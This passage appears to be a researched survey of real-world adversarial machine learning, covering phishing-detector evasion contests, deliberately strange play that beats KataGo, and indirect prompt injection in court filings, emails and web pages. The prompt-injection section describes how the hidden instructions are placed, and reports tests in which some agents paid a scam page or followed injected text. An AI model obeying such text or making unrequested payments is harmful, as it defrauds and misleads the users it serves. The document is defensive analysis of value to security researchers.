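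People recognised the real evasive pages as phishing more easily than they recognised ordinary phishing pages. A phisher who alters a page to get past the detector may therefore fool a smaller share of the people who see it. Suppose an ordinary page has a 10% chance of getting past the detector and then fools half its visitors, while a page with a blurred logo has a 40% chance and fools 30%. With 1,000 pages of each kind and one potential visitor per page, the ordinary pages would fool 50 people and the blurred ones 120. If the blurred pages fooled only 10% of their visitors, they would fool 40 people, fewer than the ordinary pages.

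The real evasive pages may have been easier to spot for reasons other than their tricks. The ordinary phishing pages came from a collection published in 2018, and the evasive ones from July 2022. The evasive pages also covered only eight of the 15 brands, and their makers may have been more careless in other ways. Yuan and colleagues were surprised to find that people who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at recognising phishing pages that imitated it, and they suspect overconfidence is the reason.

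*Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti) tested 12 attacks on 18 phishing detectors. Realistic attacks that needed few resources reduced detection by 3% to 10%, and the most realistic ones had no statistically significant effect on some detectors. The detection rate could fall from 95% to zero when an attacker could change both the page and the features that the detector computed from it. But changing the features directly requires access to the detector's internals. The researchers thought phishers were unlikely to invest that much, because phishing is meant to be cheap and most attempts fail anyway.

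### Facebook's four layers

On a large platform, an attacker's picture may never reach the image classifier that it was designed to fool. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook deals with spam, such as a pornographic image posted with a link. An attacker has to get through four layers:

- Automation: is a program, rather than a person, doing this? This layer also stops attackers who send many test posts in a short time.
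- Access: did the user get permission to post legitimately, or is the account fake or stolen?
- Activity: does the account behave like a spammer's, for example in how quickly it acts and how it interacts with other users?
- Application: does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

The deep learning models that researchers usually attack are used mostly in the last layer. Any layer may also contain simpler models and hand-written rules, and some of the checks in the first three need no machine learning. If a layer flags something as malicious, a further step determines whether to remove the post, ban the user, show a CAPTCHA or wait.

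Facebook's defenses make it much harder for a spammer to learn from trial and error. Lowd and Meek's spammer could find a filter's weak points because it gave consistent answers to every test message. A spammer on Facebook usually can't tell which layer blocked a post, may get different responses to the same post, and may have to wait for a verdict. If the spammer alters a picture enough to fool the nudity detector, but Facebook blocks the post because the account looks fake, the spammer may wrongly conclude that the alteration failed.

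Someone who posts rarely and imitates a normal user could get through the first three layers. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, but they argue that such attacks will be rare because a single spam post earns very little. Their argument is convincing for people selling counterfeit sunglasses, but less so for an attacker with one valuable target, who can justify spending weeks on an account.

They give no figures for how much each layer stops, and they warn that a complex system is not necessarily robust. The security company's phishing detector also had several components, and blurred logos still interfered with its detection.

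### A contest scored by queries

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which people attacked phishing detectors on purpose. The nine participants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the code so that seven detectors each gave a phishing probability below 0.1. Ties went to whoever had sent the fewest queries. Four participants got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

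| Place | Queries | First and last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | days 31 and 42 |
| 2 | 343 | days 31 and 41 |
| 3 | 608 | days 5 and 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | days 17 and 42 |

Ryan Reeves, who came third, and the winners, from the security company Kaspersky, both relied on knowing how web pages work. Reeves worked through a list of popular websites until he found one, Adobe's homepage, that all seven detectors accepted. He encoded the phishing page and put it inside Adobe's code, with a script that swapped it in when a browser opened the file. The winners also encoded the phishing page, but mixed it with Bible verses so that the characters occurred in more natural proportions.

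The altered page had to look exactly the same as the original in a browser, but contestants could change the code behind it as much as they liked. The organisers rejected one of Reeves's early methods because it changed the screenshot slightly. The seven detectors examined only the code. A detector that examines screenshots, as the security company's does, would have received the same image for the original and the disguised page.

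Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, and the winners used the fewest. Apruzzese and colleagues call this measure misleading. The winners, two people at Kaspersky, took until the last of the 42 days, or up to 84 person-days, while Reeves worked alone and finished within 12 days.

Nobody recorded how many of those days the teams spent working. The Kaspersky team wrote that they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their minds when they started and saw that the leader had needed only 343. The leader reached that total on day 41. Seven hours later, the Kaspersky team submitted nine pages that all evaded every detector. If their account is accurate, they did most of the work in less than a day. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt the account, since the team had already made a submission on day 31 and had known for weeks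 that 608 queries was the total to beat.

The query count doesn't show whether the winning attack took hours or months of labour. The fourth-placed team automated its queries, so it probably spent less effort on each one. Sending many queries didn't guarantee success either. The participant who came last sent 110,222 and scored three points out of 70.

The contest was easier than real phishing in one respect, because each query returned an exact probability. Someone attacking the security company's detector would have to subscribe to its product, open the phishing page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

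Simple disguises have done well in other contests. The winning attackers in a 2020 malware contest hid malicious programs inside other programs and got all of them past every detector. Gao, Ampel and Samtani disguised page code in the 2022 phishing contest and came third with 46 of 80 points.

### Counting labour as a cost

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues assigned a penalty to each word an attacker changed, but did not count the work of planning the attack. To see how researchers now treat the resources an attack requires, Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Just 20% included experiments on real systems.

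More than half of the 88 papers measured a cost, usually queries for an attack or lost performance for a defence, while 27% did not mention costs. Three gave a cost in money. One priced the projectors it used to fool object detectors, and some of the projectors cost a few hundred dollars. The other two calculated that their queries to commercial services would cost a few dollars. According to the slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, none of the measurements included people's time. The survey did not cover machine learning conferences such as ICLR.

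Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include costs for both the attacker and the defender. The defender estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what it would earn with what it would cost the attacker, including labour. The defender combines that likelihood with the damage a successful attack would do, and pays for a defence only if the risk justifies it. A devastating attack may not be worth defending against if nobody has a reason to carry it out. The researchers suggest using the time programmers took to write an attack's code as a rough measure of labour, though they admit this is imperfect.

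Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar argument on Twitter in July 2022. He wrote that the main expense for a criminal business is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable pattern, rather than computing the adversarial change. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, a researcher in the field, replied that the research was still useful because it showed which designs were especially insecure. Apruzzese and colleagues thought that both had a point, but that Berlin was talking about mass attacks, while researchers often have subtle ones in mind.

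An invented example shows how much depends on scale. A phisher can blur logos by hand for $5 a page, which gets 30% of pages past a detector. A gradient-based tool costs $20,000 to build and nothing to run, and gets 80% through. If each page that gets through earns $40, the blurred pages make an average profit of $7 each and the tool makes $32 a page before the cost of building it. The tool pays for itself after 800 pages:

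20,000 / (32 − 7) = 800

A phisher with 100 pages would do better to blur the logos. A gang with 10,000 would do better to build the tool, unless the detector's owner learns to recognise its output before the 800th page, when the tool would break even. Berlin was betting that the owner would. The break-even point also depends on labour costs, and would fall to 80 pages if a language model could write most of the tool and cut its cost to $2,000.

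### Attacks that leave no record

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" ends less firmly than its title suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues write, "Perhaps real attackers do compute gradients", but nobody can prove it yet, and they call for better forensic methods.

The small number of recorded incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a successful attack makes a malicious page look innocent and the victim may never find out why the detector missed it. If each gradient attack had a 1% chance of being recognised and reported by its victim, 50 attacks would produce no reports 61% of the time. The database search also ended in August 2022, so it doesn't cover later attacks.

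Surveys of practitioners have a related weakness. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022) reports that practitioners often confuse attacks on machine learning with threats that have no direct connection to it, so their answers are not reliable evidence of how often the attacks happen. The surveys do support the claim that companies give the problem a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kumar and others of 28 companies, most of which did not know how to answer questions about these attacks and worried mainly about poisoning. In 2022, Grosse and others asked hundreds of practitioners about defences, and the general response was "Why do so?"

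Apruzzese and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. In 2021, Sun and others found that 41% of the machine-learning mobile apps they studied did nothing to protect their models. An attacker could probably extract the parameters from such an app and compute gradients without any special access. Gradients would also have been useful against Gmail's file-type classifier, whose parameters were public.

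Attackers can also search systematically without gradients, as Xu and colleagues' program did with PDFs. In an appendix to the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues consider an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. So even if no criminal has ever computed a gradient, some may be running automated searches. Under the broad definition, a page with a blurred logo is also an adversarial example, however the phisher came up with it.

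In their advice on defences, Apruzzese and colleagues call for more research on attackers with limited knowledge, since these are more common than attackers who know everything. A reviewer objected that a defence is useful if it holds against an attacker who can only send queries, but not if it works only because the attacker doesn't know about it. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the distinction.

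### Network intrusion detection

Researchers who study network intrusion detection systems, which monitor traffic for signs of an attack, have continued the argument about gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is impractical, particularly against models that change over time. Lowd and Meek's results on frequent retraining give that view some support.

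*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons for doubting that gradient attacks are practical against network intrusion detectors. Real attackers cannot see a deployed model's gradients, outsiders are not supposed to be able to query the system, and its features depend on one another. For example, a detector might use the number of packets in a connection, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. If an attacker sends 100 packets containing 50,000 bytes, the average has to be 500 bytes. A gradient attack might raise the average to 800 without changing the other two numbers, but no real connection could have those features.

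The first two reasons depend on the system. An attacker who cannot see the model may still be able to train substitutes, as the Gmail researchers did, but this requires similar data. The third reason is the problem of turning a list of features back into a real object, which Pierazzi and colleagues solved for Android apps.

Both papers on intrusion detection also cite Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that nobody has identified a real attacker who computes gradients. The 2026 paper therefore repeats the evidence from 2022 without adding to it.

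Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr showed in 2021 that an attacker could alter live traffic without knowing which packets would come next. Apruzzese and colleagues praised this as a realistic test, because the attacker has to commit to each change before seeing the rest of the connection. But they cautioned that a sophisticated attack by someone with very little knowledge or access may be unrealistic if a simpler one would achieve the same goal. Simpler attacks do sometimes work in intrusion detection. For example, Apruzzese and others had evaded detectors of botnets, which are networks of infected computers, by adding a few junk bytes to the traffic.

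## Go programs beaten by deliberately strange play

In a game, an attacker can influence the opposing program's input only by making legal moves. There is no original input to alter, so there is no limit to set on how much it may be changed. Researchers call a rule for choosing an action in each situation a "policy", and one that wins by making the opponent's program play badly an "adversarial policy".

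Many attackers outside games can also influence a system's input only through their own actions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels. A trader can send orders that a rival's program will see, but cannot rewrite other people's orders.

### Robots that win by lying down

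Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play (playing against versions of themselves). In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The researchers trained a new blocker against a runner that had stopped learning, using less than 3% as much practice as the runner had had. The new blocker never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of the time because the runner fell over without being touched.

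The researchers then blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against a normal one. The runner had therefore been falling because of what it saw of the blocker's body. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner.

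Further training against the new blocker cut the runner's losses to it from 87% to about 10%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found another blocker that won at least as often, this time by tripping the runner up.

These robots were worse than people at the tasks, so better players might have been harder to fool.

### A superhuman target

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether deliberately strange play could beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

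KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program can also search possible continuations before it moves, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits per move.

There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. It had learned by self-play, so it had trained against an opponent that was trying to beat it. Idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy nobody can exploit. An attacker also has only a limited number of legal moves each turn.

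Lan and others had used an attack closer to the usual one on images. They added two moves to a board, which caused KataGo to play badly when it did little search. Wang and colleagues objected that an attacker who could force moves on the opponent would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Their own attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

### Practising against a frozen copy

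The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not see its parameters or compute gradients through it. This "grey-box" access is available to anyone who can run a copy of the program.

Wang and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network, the adversary, by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. At first it would have lost every game to the full program, so it started against early, weaker versions. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

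The adversary also searched for moves differently from an ordinary Go program. Suppose it can play a safe move with a 30% chance of winning, or set a trap that works only if the opponent overlooks it. An ordinary search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's moves. If the adversary's network would avoid the trap 95% of the time, the trap appears to have only a 5% chance of winning. The modified search instead uses the network of the opponent, KataGo. If that network would fall into the trap 80% of the time, the estimated chance of winning is 80%, and the adversary sets the trap.

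The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, an area does not count as a player's territory if enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones are doomed. The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered elsewhere. KataGo passed before capturing them, the adversary also passed, and the adversary won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

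Some readers dismissed this as a technicality. Tony Wang replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules, and that more search would reveal that passing loses. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new adversary.

### The circular group

The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It builds a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround that group with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

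| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Search clearly helps, but KataGo still lost most of the games with ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

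The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo and has not found a way to become strong with less computation.

The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never practised against. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs. The adversary's modified search put it at a disadvantage, because it still predicted KataGo's moves instead of those of the actual opponent.

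People transferred the method much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed before play begins. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. Others have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

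### Why normal games did not reveal it

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

A comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post about the attack, suggests that it works because circular groups were so rare in self-play that training barely rewarded the network for handling them correctly. If such a group appears in one game in 10,000 and the program always loses when it does, its overall win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is far too little to notice. But an adversary that can create the group in nearly every game will win almost all of them.

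Even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, a program's win rate against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of its worst-case performance, as is a spam filter's accuracy on ordinary email. In Go, the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance persisted in a system that plays far better than people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result does not establish that every highly capable system has a comparable weakness.

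### Training on the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the circular attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks. The adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing a circular group.

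Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later networks and tested two further defences. Go seemed a favourable place to look for a solution, because a player can resist strange opponents without getting worse against normal ones, and people can easily teach a novice to stop the circular attack.

Against KataGo's December 2023 network, one new adversary learned a different trick, the "gift attack". KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to recapture one. The adversary has arranged the board so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo falls for this although it trained under the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

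The gift attack won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits per move, well above the roughly 64 at which it becomes superhuman. The attack worked less well when the network searched much more. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack as difficult for people to learn, although Pelrine managed to use it against KataGo when the program was limited to one visit per move.

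### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Since KataGo had learned to resist each fixed attack, Tseng and colleagues ran nine cycles of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, so that KataGo would not lose its ability to play normally.

KataGo learned from all the earlier rounds, unlike the models in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated spam game. With a moderate amount of search, it usually beat every adversary it had trained against. However, the ninth adversary, trained after the last defensive round, still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits.

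The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. It won 81% of games against that program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence helped when combined with more search.

Almost all of these adversaries captured a circular group, but they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and each version about equally easy to stop. In a reply to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer cautioned against reading much into which variant a particular adversary finds. There are many possible circular fights, and an adversary gains little by finding another once one works. A defender who trains on examples has to cover all these fights, unless the network learns the general idea as people do.

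### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which could fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimated that, with 32,768 search visits, the program played at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

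An adversary adapted to the new program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a circular attack. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 visits. Convolution was therefore not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program trained against itself faces an opponent with the same flaws, so training may never expose them.

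This table shows the results of new adversaries against each defence. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the figures are not a ranking of the defences.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
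| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Combining the two designs may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network that does so reduced the probability of a successful circular attack from 70.44% to 23.91% in a test based on 24 recorded games. Because the games were recorded, the test doesn't show whether the network would withstand an adversary that adapts to it, as the adversaries that beat the other defences did.

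### Is a frozen opponent a fair test?

Some of the adversary's success surely comes from practising thousands of games against a frozen copy of its opponent, an advantage that might also beat a person. But the mistakes it provokes are ones that amateurs avoid, and Pelrine did not need thousands of practice games against each bot to win. A person who lost a large group this way would probably be more careful in the next game, whereas a program with fixed parameters can lose the same way repeatedly.

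Programs that stop training before they are used are common outside Go too. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training does not introduce new faults. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defended program could instead keep updating while an attacker is trying to learn to beat it.

The better argument for this kind of training is that it increases the computation an attack needs. Training the original circular adversary took 2,223 days on a single V100 AI chip. Adapting it to the May 2023 network took another 1,155 days, and its win rate at 4,096 visits was still only half what it had been. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make the computation needed to exploit KataGo impractical.

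Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks may secure it, if researchers can find ways to produce attacks with less computation.

Another possible defense is to train against a varied group of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several such methods on a different two-player task and finds that they generally produced programs harder to exploit than one trained alone. A newly trained opponent still learned to beat all of them more than half the time.

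Defences designed for altered inputs are less promising. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), methods that add noise or try to detect adversarial examples work only when the attacker manipulates the environment, not when the attacker acts within it.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo remains stronger than any person in ordinary play, though perhaps by less than many people assumed. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against it and won the next two, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Shin received two handicap stones, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. By contrast, Pelrine had used the circular attack to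 beat an earlier KataGo bot while giving it nine handicap stones.

KataGo's developers have also changed its design, releasing the first official version to support transformers in July 2026. A transformer is now the highest-rated KataGo network, according to the project's training site. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share and none exploits. The site reports no tests of the new networks against trained adversaries, and the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that transformers alone would solve the problem.

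Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". He describes, in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a method that researchers first found by pitting a weak program against a strong one, and that works even when the strong program has a nine-stone handicap. His description closely matches the circular attack and suggests that top players still take the weakness seriously, but it does not test KataGo's latest networks.

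## Hidden instructions in text read by language models

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that a language model will read, intending the model to follow them. The attacker can write any text, whereas an attacker playing Go against a program is limited to legal moves. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a web page, email or document that it will read.

### Orders and reading matter in one stream

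Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails into one long text. If one email tells AI assistants to list it as urgent, that instruction reaches the model in the same form as the user's request. Developers can mark where the outside material begins, but a model may still follow instructions within it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, note that many applications have no reliable way to keep instructions and data apart.

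The programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a box meant for a name or a search term. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but a language model takes in its instructions and the material it is given to read together, as text.

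The attacker is normally a third party who controls one document and cannot see or change the user's request, like the attacker with the altered meeting recording. The victim is usually the user, whose assistant starts following the attacker's instructions. The victim could also be the opposing party in a lawsuit or the other applicants for a job.

No distance limit applies, because the attacker usually writes the whole email or page, leaving no original to measure from. Even when someone adds a hidden line to an existing document, the visible change is a poor measure of how much the model's input has changed. White text on a white background changes no pixels but can add hundreds of words to what the model reads.

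The limit on changes to photographs also kept the original label correct. With hidden instructions, the right behaviour depends on what the user asked for. If the user did not ask for a payment, making one is wrong no matter how much of the web page the attacker wrote.

### Two courts and some peer reviewers

In a motion filed in a Connecticut court on 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer included tiny white text instructing any AI model that reviewed the motion to agree with it and help reverse a clerk's earlier ruling. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that the judge noticed unusual white space while reading the file on paper, and that the resulting decision is apparently the first in the United States to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

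*Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no ruling. The judge punished the attempt anyway, comparing it to a private message to the court that the other side cannot see. The judge did not believe the plaintiff's claim to have been auditing the court's AI systems. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the plaintiff kept hiding things in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a video.

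The judge withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required paper filings. This also keeps hidden white text from reaching a language model, since white text printed on white paper doesn't show up in a scan.

Lawyers in a Brazilian labour court had tried something similar earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that an AI system did read that filing and flagged the hidden text. The lawyers were fined $16,000.

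Researchers had already tried the method on peer reviewers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. The instructions were in white or very small type. One professor defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who hand their work to AI. The plaintiff in Connecticut later offered a similar defence, claiming to be conducting an audit.

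This defence is weak, because an instruction to include some unusual phrase would expose an AI reviewer just as well as an instruction to give praise, without improving the paper's chances. Website owners already use traps of this kind. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 instructions designed to make AI visitors reveal themselves, for instance in sign-up forms and on forums.

### An email with two readers

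Some phishing emails now contain hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research that the security company Barracuda published on 7 October. The email in that research looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, so the recipient could open the file but many scanners could not.

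If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could still make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. Barracuda also described an invoice email that contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's bank details.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no victims. Even if the hidden text works, someone still has to open the attachment or send the money. The attacker loses little by including the hidden text, because the message is still an ordinary phishing email if the recipient has no assistant or the assistant does not follow the instruction.

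### Pages that ask an agent to pay

An agent, a model that can act as well as answer, might complete a fraud without the user doing anything. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* gives a first-hand account of a page built for this purpose. The page was disguised as documentation for programming software and used keywords to rank higher in search results. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them ways to pay. The visible text asked human programmers for the same payment.

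Zscaler, a security company, built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it on 26 language models in a sealed test environment with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and was told to operate independently, so the test measured what could happen with few safeguards.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site. No model did so when Zscaler also supplied the real site. When Zscaler left out the real site, GPT-5.4 treated the fake as official in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

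OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists financial losses among the results. Zscaler's own post does not support this. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler thought the payments might come from earlier scams. The page also accepted cards, so the wallet's records would not include every payment. Zscaler did establish that somebody built the pages and that some models would have paid.

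SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes Amit Banker of Zscaler, who suspects the low price was deliberate, because a few dollars would fall within an agent's usual spending limit. Small payments can be profitable if the page is cheap to run. For example, if it costs $50 to set up and 1% of visiting agents pay $3, the attacker earns an average of three cents a visit and breaks even after about 1,667 visits.

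### How much of this text is on the web

Khodayari and colleagues made the most systematic count so far. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

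The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample. A single site can repeat the same line on thousands of pages, so the number of hosts better indicates how many people do this. Two other search services, which find servers that Common Crawl may miss, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table shows the apparent aims of these injections. Some have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

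| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

In most cases the website's operator wrote the text, and the usual targets were programs that collect web pages for AI companies. It is debatable who the attacker is, because a site owner who hides an instruction to produce nonsense may see the visiting program as the intruder.

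About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and many others were hidden by their colour, size or position. The practice is also older than the 2026 reports might suggest. Of the Common Crawl pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

The count is a minimum because the search missed unfamiliar wording, disguised text and most languages other than English. It would also miss a site that shows its instructions only to particular AI agents, as a careful criminal's site might.

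Google also scanned Common Crawl and found that most matches were educational material. SecurityWeek reports that the others included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine manipulation, helpful guidance and some malicious text. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google saw little sign of the advanced methods described in recent research, and mostly found individuals who seemed to be experimenting or joking. The increase is hard to interpret because, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, Google did not publish an estimate of how common the text is.

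### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections from their collection by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
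| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the code that marks a sentence as hidden but keeps the sentence. The sentence then reaches the model as ordinary content. The low figures for the last two formats are partly misleading because many of those pages were too long for some models to process.

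Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text. The two commercial models with unpublished parameters followed 0.6% across all formats. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway.

These rates mostly describe crude, often copied text, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. Stronger attacks succeed more often, especially with repeated attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test that the security company Gray Swan had built from strong attacks. The attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The other models in the comparison, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were more vulnerable. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the figures are a dated guide to the risk in late 2026.

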